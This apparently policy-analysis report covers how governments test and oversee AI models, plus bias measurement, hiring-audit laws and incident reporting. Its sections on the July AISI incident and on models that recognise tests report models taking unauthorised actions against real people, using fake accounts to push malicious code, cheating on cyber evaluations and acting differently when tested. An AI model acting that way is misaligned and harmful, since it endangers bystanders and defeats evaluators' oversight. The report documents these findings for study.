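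In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they argued secrecy helps the biggest developers, who had seen a preview when most smaller and open-source companies had not. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

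In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that the arrangement is a licensing system in practice. He relies mainly on events in June and July. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A company that has seen a competitor lose access to its market may not feel free to refuse a request. Conner concludes that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them.

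Other reports support parts of this account. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing CNBC, that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners with early access to their cyber models. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

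Conner's label is open to challenge because the order forbids compulsory licensing, OpenAI agreed to the limits, and export controls are a separate legal power. These events also came before the August framework, so they cannot show how officials have applied it. The label still seems fair for the few leading developers that summer, since OpenAI had planned an open launch and held it back until the government was satisfied. In some ways a company is worse off than under an ordinary licensing law, under which the criteria would normally be public and applicants could appeal. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the rules.

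### The United Kingdom

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and developers give it models voluntarily. This voluntary arrangement has worked fairly well. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to pre-release testing by both AISI and CAISI. AISI also publishes some of its findings, so outsiders can learn more from AISI's testing than from the classified American benchmarks.

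In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters summary of Politico's reporting. Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the UK's AI Security Institute for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

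The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that Britain's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies. A British law requiring developers to submit models would not completely solve this, because an American company could face conflicting instructions from the two governments. AISI can still test a model after its release, but by then any dangerous capability is already available to the public.

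AISI also had to limit its own work after a cyber evaluation in July, when models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with them, but this access also made the test more dangerous to run. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, and began monitoring tests in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

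### The European Union

The AI Act makes developers responsible for most of the testing. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier developer. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (attempts to make it misbehave), and reduce the risks it finds. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they release it and, in many cases, to use independent evaluators.

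The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must then provide access through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code if necessary. AISI has no comparable right to demand access. But the AI Office's power is mainly investigative, and a developer does not have to wait for the office to test a model before releasing it.

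High-risk systems will have separate rules once the postponed duties begin. Before selling one, the developer will have to complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. Developers will do this check themselves for most of the listed uses, but an outside body will have to do it for some biometric systems and many regulated products, such as medical devices.

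### China

China requires both testing and official clearance. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public and exempt research and internal use. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file it with the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator's local and national offices review the filing before launch, so the process works much like licensing. A service built on a model that has already completed the process can usually register through a simpler procedure.

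A technical document from February 2024 set out what the assessment should contain, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 follows the same approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy and other people's rights. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

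The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. China's pre-release tests also cover discrimination, which AISI's list of priorities leaves out. But much of the assessment concerns political censorship, so passing it is poor evidence that a model is safe. A pass mark of 90% would also allow a model to pass if it gave unacceptable answers to one question in ten.

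### Models that recognise tests

A test is most useful when the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. AISI describes this as an important limitation of its results. People may expect it to make models look safer than they are, much as drivers slow down near a speed camera.

The July incident suggests that believing a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the original test in simulations. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This reasoning does not show that the model is harmless, because the people in the original incident were real. The model also frequently attacked in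 situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

Good behaviour is equally hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. Training may have improved the newer models, which would be good news about how they will behave in real use. They may instead have become better at recognising tests, in which case the results tell officials very little.

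Testers can make scenarios more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. AISI built a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often than with the standard version. However, a model that does not mention a test may still have recognised one. Cheating also distorts results. Every model in one AISI analysis tried to cheat on some cyber evaluations, so a high score may come from exploiting a loophole in the test rather than from hacking skill.

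### Why tests miss rare failures

Suppose a government tests a model 10,000 times and it never fails. If the true chance of failure in each run is *p*, the probability of getting no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. When there are no failures, statisticians approximate this bound by dividing three by the number of runs.

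If a test can only rule out failure rates above 3 in 10,000, a model that people use 100 million times a day could still fail up to 30,000 times daily. The true number may be much lower, or even zero. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the government would need about 300 million test runs without a failure.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test runs without a failure, yet at 100 million uses a day it would fail about 1,000 times daily. Expensive tests are much worse at detecting rare failures. AISI notes that expert red teamers usually try each scenario only once, and after a single run without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95% (at 95% confidence).

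A short test can miss even frequent failures. In the July evaluation, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each run independently had that same chance of failure, a five-run test would have found no failures about 31% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Real use may differ because malicious users look for weaknesses, and once they find one they can use it repeatedly and tell others. Red teamers therefore look for weaknesses themselves, and they can find in an afternoon a failure that random testing would almost never produce. But if they find nothing, nobody can calculate a failure rate from that result, because they did not choose their attempts at random.

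Searching existing records can be done on a much larger scale than running new tests. After its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work for signs of internet access. A Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, and no others as serious. No government could run that many tests in a 30-day window, but a developer produces that many records in its ordinary work.

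## Measuring unfair treatment

Unfair treatment rarely shows in a single case, unlike a dangerous answer. If a hiring tool rejects a woman, she may have been unqualified, and so may the next woman it rejects. Different ways of comparing a tool's decisions by group can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the tool is fair.

### The main measures

The table uses hiring as the example. "Qualified" means that the person would do the job well.

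| Measure | Formula for one group | When groups are equal on it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group | Applicants from every group have the same chance of selection |
| False-positive rate | Unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | Unqualified people have the same chance of getting through |
| False-negative rate | Qualified people rejected ÷ all qualified people | Qualified people run the same risk of rejection |
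| Calibration | Share of people with a given score who are qualified | A score of 70 means the same thing for everyone |

The best-known threshold for the selection-rate ratio is the US *four-fifths rule*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their guidelines on employee selection. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and an employer can still defend a tool that falls below it by showing that the tool picks people who do the job better.

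Calculating the selection-rate ratio requires only each applicant's group and the decision made about them. The other measures also require knowing who was qualified. An employer eventually learns how well its new staff perform, but it rarely learns how the people it turned away would have performed, so it usually cannot calculate a false-negative rate. This is probably one reason hiring rules rely so heavily on selection rates.

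### Why the measures conflict

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In the first group 500 are qualified, and in the second 200 are. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' *base rates*. The tool selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects in each group are qualified. It therefore selects 500 people from the first group (400 qualified, 100 not) and 200 from the second (160 qualified, 40 not).

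This tool treats the two groups equally by two standards. Qualified people have the same chance of being selected in both groups, and a "yes" is equally reliable in both. But an unqualified person has a 20% chance of being selected in the first group (100 of 500) and a 5% chance in the second (40 of 800). The selection-rate ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Better software would not remove the conflict unless it made no mistakes. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of selected people who are qualified, and *m* the false-negative rate, then

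false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had similarly proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a calibrated risk score can have balanced errors in both directions only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

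A dispute over COMPAS, software that some US courts used to predict reoffending, made the problem of measuring unfair treatment famous. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly labelled about 45% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

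A government therefore has to choose a measure, preferably before it sees the results. The choice depends mostly on which mistake does the most harm. In police face searches that is a false positive, which can send an innocent person to jail, and in cancer screening it is usually a false negative. Officials should also ask whether they trust the base rates. Arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol, and performance ratings partly reflect what managers think of women or older staff, so a tool can be well calibrated to records that are themselves biased.

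### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose a hiring tool selects 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 75 of 500 in group B. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But some of the 5-point gap could be luck. The usual 95% interval for the gap is

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 500),

or about 1 to 9 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. It does not follow that the tool's underlying ratio is below 0.8. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.59 to 0.96, so these data are good evidence of a gap and much weaker evidence of one that breaks the rule.

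An employer with a fifth as many applicants and the same selection rates would select 40 of 200 in group A and 15 of 100 in group B. The ratio would still be 0.75, but the interval for the gap would run from about −4 to 14 points. The employer would fail the four-fifths rule even though the data are consistent with no difference between the groups.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 20% and 19% would differ by far more than chance can explain, even though the ratio of 0.95 passes easily. An audit should report the ratio, the interval and the number of people. It also needs enough people in each group it examines, which is difficult for narrow groups such as Asian women over 50. These calculations assume a single test on a fixed sample, so an auditor who repeats the test every month needs stricter limits to avoid false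 alarms.

### Face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the longest series of government tests of this kind. It has evaluated commercial face recognition since 2000, and by 2002 it was reporting differences by sex and age. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with government photographs that the developers have not seen. The testers know who is in each photograph, so they can count *false matches*, where the software links photographs of two different people, and *false non-matches*, where it fails to link two photographs of the same person.

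The best-known results, now seven years old, come from Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019). *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 when each algorithm's threshold for declaring a match was held constant. They were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for Eastern Europeans, and higher for women than for men. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

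Two findings were evidence that such gaps can be avoided. Many algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests, but does not prove, that the training photographs affect the gaps. The most accurate algorithms also tended to have smaller gaps, and a few of them showed no detectable difference in false positives when they searched a large database.

NIST now tests face recognition algorithms continuously in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and publishes error rates by age, sex and region of birth as developers submit new versions. By 2025 the leading algorithms were far more accurate than those of 2019, but false match rates still differed between groups, and the size of the difference varied widely between algorithms. Average accuracy doesn't show these differences, so buyers should also check a product's results by group.

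Unlike most other testers, NIST has a legal source of photographs, certain knowledge of the right answers, and developers who want to rank well in its tests. But it often lacked data on race and used country of birth instead. It also tests the software alone, while errors in practice also depend on the camera, the threshold the police choose and whether an officer checks the match. Britain's National Physical Laboratory came closer to actual use when it tested the search software for the UK's national police database. In results from December 2025, searches at one of the lower thresholds produced false positives for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people.

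### New York City's Local Law 144

Hiring tools have no equivalent of the NIST tests, so New York City requires employers to have the tools audited. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city's Local Law 144 was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year.

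The audits are narrow. The auditor calculates selection rates and their ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires no figures on age or disability. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, but it must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

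The law's definition of a tool makes it easy for employers to avoid the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters glance at the ranking but say they decide for themselves can conclude that the law doesn't apply. It has a good reason to do so, since publishing a low ratio might attract a lawsuit.

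*Null Compliance* reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 373 employers without a published audit, some had no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition or may have broken the law. Outsiders can't tell these three cases apart, which is what the paper's title refers to. By November 2024, only 116 published audits were known, in a city with hundreds of thousands of employers.

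The city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of their auditors, the data and the public posting.

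The agency replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But an agency that misses most complaints will not see much evidence. The review also left out the employers most likely to be breaking the law, because all 32 companies in it had published audits.

The agency accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised better handling of complaints, demonstrations of the tools and help from the city's technology office. But Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations in the audit. Its approach may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission,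 and more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm expects automated decisions to be among the agency's priorities.

### The missing data

Every measure in the table requires knowing which group each person belongs to, but employers and lenders often don't know. Applicants may decline to state their race, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. US law generally forbids lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds errors. New York City requires auditors to use recorded data, or test data if there are too few records, rather than guess which group someone belongs to.

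In the European Union, privacy law treats race, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not on this list, so a European employer can check for gaps between men and women much more easily than between ethnic groups. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed sensitive data to find and correct bias. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments, extends this exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

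The text, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary. An organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
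- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

For systems outside the high-risk category, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

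These protections are sensible for records of people's ethnic origins or illnesses, but two of them make monitoring harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out sending the records to an outside auditor, who might have to supply the test and let the company's own staff run it, leaving the company in charge of evidence that could count against it. Because the data must be deleted once the bias is corrected, anyone who wants to check a year later whether it has returned will have to collect the data again. Article 4a has applied since the amendments entered into force in the summer of 2026. But as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, organisations must still comply with the EU's general data protection law, so a cautious company may decide not to test for bias.

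### Auditing language models that screen CVs

Researchers can avoid the data problem by inventing the applicants. They give a model CVs that differ only in the name, or that have names assigned at random, and compare the results. Economists have long tested human employers in the same way, by sending them fictitious applications. With a language model, researchers can repeat the test hundreds of thousands of times, which also solves the problem of small samples.

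An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 CVs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, and gave Black men lower ones. At a typical cut-off, the differences changed a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The effect on one applicant is small, but the total effect could be large if many employers use the same few models. David Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two candidates for 70 occupations. The study swapped the names between CVs to keep the comparison fair, and the models chose the woman about 57% of the time. They also favoured the candidate listed first in the prompt. This bias is unrelated to any protected group, so a selection-rate ratio by sex or race would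 miss it.

The direction of the bias varies between studies. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that the text-matching models they tested preferred CVs with white-sounding names in 85% of comparisons. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found preferences for Black candidates over white ones and for women over men. Their main result was that models that seemed fair with a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate became biased once the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups.

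A developer's test that finds no bias in a model is weak evidence about an employer's own system, which has different instructions and applicants. The models in these studies are also out of date, and the findings may not hold for their successors. Auditors would do better to reuse the studies' method than to rely on their numbers, and to test the system as the employer has set it up. Swapping names also misses bias from other parts of a CV, such as a gap in employment that may reflect illness or childcare.

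Having a human make the final choice may not do much to prevent unfair treatment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to pick candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them in up to 90% of cases. This casts doubt on Local Law 144's exclusion of many tools on the grounds that a person decides.

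### The dispute over disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking rule that shuts out one group at a higher rate without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in a 1971 case about a power company that required a high school diploma for jobs that did not need one, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. An employer whose test shuts out one group at a higher rate can defend it as job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would have worked and that the employer refused it.

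In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, closed its remaining disparate-impact cases that September. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules applying the concept to organisations that receive federal money.

The administration argues that a gap in outcomes doesn't prove discrimination, because groups may differ in experience, education or interest in the job. An employer who fears a lawsuit over the gap may start to hire by race to close it, which would itself be disparate treatment. This worry is more reasonable because a small employer can easily fail the four-fifths rule by chance.

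Defenders of the standard reply that software has no intentions to uncover. A model that was never given applicants' race can still score people lower for their postcode or college, and the company may not know it. Comparing outcomes is often the only way to find out. Defenders also point out that a gap only starts the inquiry, since the employer can then try to justify the test.

Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. The administration objects to liability, while a regulator may want the ratio only to decide where to look. If officials treat a low ratio as a reason to ask questions, the employer has little need to hire by quota. But once no agency will act on the ratio, companies have less reason to calculate it. The dispute affects name-swapping tests less. If a model scores the same CV lower under a different name, that looks like disparate treatment,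 which both sides regard as wrong, whichever group is disadvantaged.

The change also binds only the federal government, so workers can still sue under the statutes. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide group action in *Mobley v. Workday* on a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantages applicants over 40. Local Law 144 audits do not test for age bias.

### Colorado's law

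Colorado had gone further than any other state. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful disparate impact, in decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters, and required deployers to assess the impact of their systems. The law never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued, claiming that parts of the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

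The state repealed the act before the court settled the constitutional questions. The replacement passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). In July, a federal proposal against state AI laws still named Colorado's ban, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

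Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly gives rights to individuals. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a deployer must tell people when it uses a tool that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Developers must give deployers documentation, including known limitations, and both must keep records for at least three years. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and until 2030 the Attorney General must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Existing discrimination law still applies.

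In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC reports that the state dropped the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the Attorney General. EPIC also objects to the law's many exemptions. The impact assessments are the biggest loss for monitoring. An explanation may help a rejected applicant spot a wrong date of birth, but it does not show whether the tool rejects older people twice as often as younger people. The records could help an investigator find such a pattern, but only if they include people's ages or other group traits.

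The two sides are now disputing the detailed rules, which the Attorney General published in draft on 6 October. Under the draft, officials would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this "conflates correlation with causation". A reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would also trigger the presumption. The Chamber also says that companies cannot realistically name every source of their data, and it wants them to have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. EPIC argues that many of the draft rules are too weak and would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

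The Chamber is right that a reviewer's agreement with a tool does not prove that the tool influenced the decision. But a company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer examined substantial other information, and the company holds the evidence. New York's experience suggests what happens when employers instead decide for themselves whether a tool matters enough to count.

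California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but reach fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that they apply only when a tool substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's law also covers tools that merely assist. California generally requires businesses to let people opt out of the tool or appeal to a human. Employers are exempt if they use the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exemption gives employers a reason to measure whether their tools discriminate.

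## Reporting and investigating incidents

Tests and audits find problems that someone has thought to look for. Officials learn about many other problems only after a company, a victim or a journalist reports that something has gone wrong. Several laws now require AI companies to report their most serious incidents, but these duties are too new for anyone to know how well they work. Crash reporting for automated vehicles began in 2021, so it has a longer record.

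### From event to remedy

Someone has to notice an incident before it can be reported. A car crash is easy to notice, but a sick person who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never connect the advice with the harm that followed.

The company then decides whether the event meets the law's threshold. Under the AI Act, a *serious incident* is one where an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's draft guidance gives examples of malfunctions, including wrong classifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation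 on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A company has to report a malfunction only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

A short deadline gives officials an earlier warning, but the first report will contain less. The AI Act therefore lets a company send an incomplete report and finish it later. The deadline usually starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company can avoid it by not looking for incidents.

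Whoever receives the reports has to triage them, or sort them by urgency. In the EU, most reports will go to a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that checks products on the market. It must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a frontier developer, but the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, a legal research site, gives no deadline. Singer and colleagues list triage among the choices California still has to make.

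The company usually does the first investigation. The AI Act requires it to assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, because a quick fix can destroy evidence. SB 53's reporting rules do not require an investigation or a correction, but large developers must describe in their frameworks how they respond to critical incidents.

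The public may learn very little from this process. California's first anonymised summary is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028.

### Comparing the reporting duties

| Rules | What counts | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The four kinds of harm listed above | Developers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
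| EU template for general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
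| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same as California | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |

The EU template also calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, explains that New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

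California's threshold excludes most near misses. If a model escapes its developer's control and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report it as a loss of control. The developer must still report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If nobody was injured, SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report its models' four break-ins during cyber evaluations. Excluding near misses is a weakness because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

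If a company hides an incident that it should report, California's whistleblower protections cover any employee who reports it, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

### Does Article 73 have any effect yet?

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists its duties as in force. In practice, it probably requires nothing yet, because it covers only developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2027 or later. The amended text that Osborne Clarke published shows that the EU postponed the part of the law containing those rules but left Article 73, which is in a later chapter, on its original date.

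Developers of hiring tools probably don't have to report incidents yet, because the law's list of covered uses takes effect only through the postponed classification rules. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also counts incident reporting among the duties of the high-risk regime. A regulator could still argue that the duty already applies because hiring tools are plainly on the list. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published a final version by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

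Some systems may never come under Article 73, because the exemption for systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin probably covers incident reporting too. If so, the developer of a hiring tool from 2026 that a private employer still uses in 2030 would have no duty to report incidents unless the tool's design had changed significantly. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, so for now the EU can expect reports about the most powerful models but not about software that ranks job applicants.

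### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has required named carmakers and robotaxi companies to report crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and *driver assistance*, which controls steering and speed but requires a person to watch the road at all times. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if either technology was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

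NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the car was driving itself, they must also report within five days when any vehicle needs towing. They report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A company must report even if it has not verified the facts, and the reporting period begins even if it learns of the crash only from a news story or a lawsuit. This makes it harder for a company to avoid reporting by not looking into a crash.

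The 2025 version is less strict than the one before it. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Mayer Brown (2025). They now have five, which is still much shorter than the 15 days allowed in the EU and California. NHTSA also ended most duplicate reporting by several companies and no longer requires monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. These changes save a lot of paperwork, but NHTSA can no longer easily tell a company that had no crashes from one that failed to report them. The $1,000 threshold also makes it hard to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

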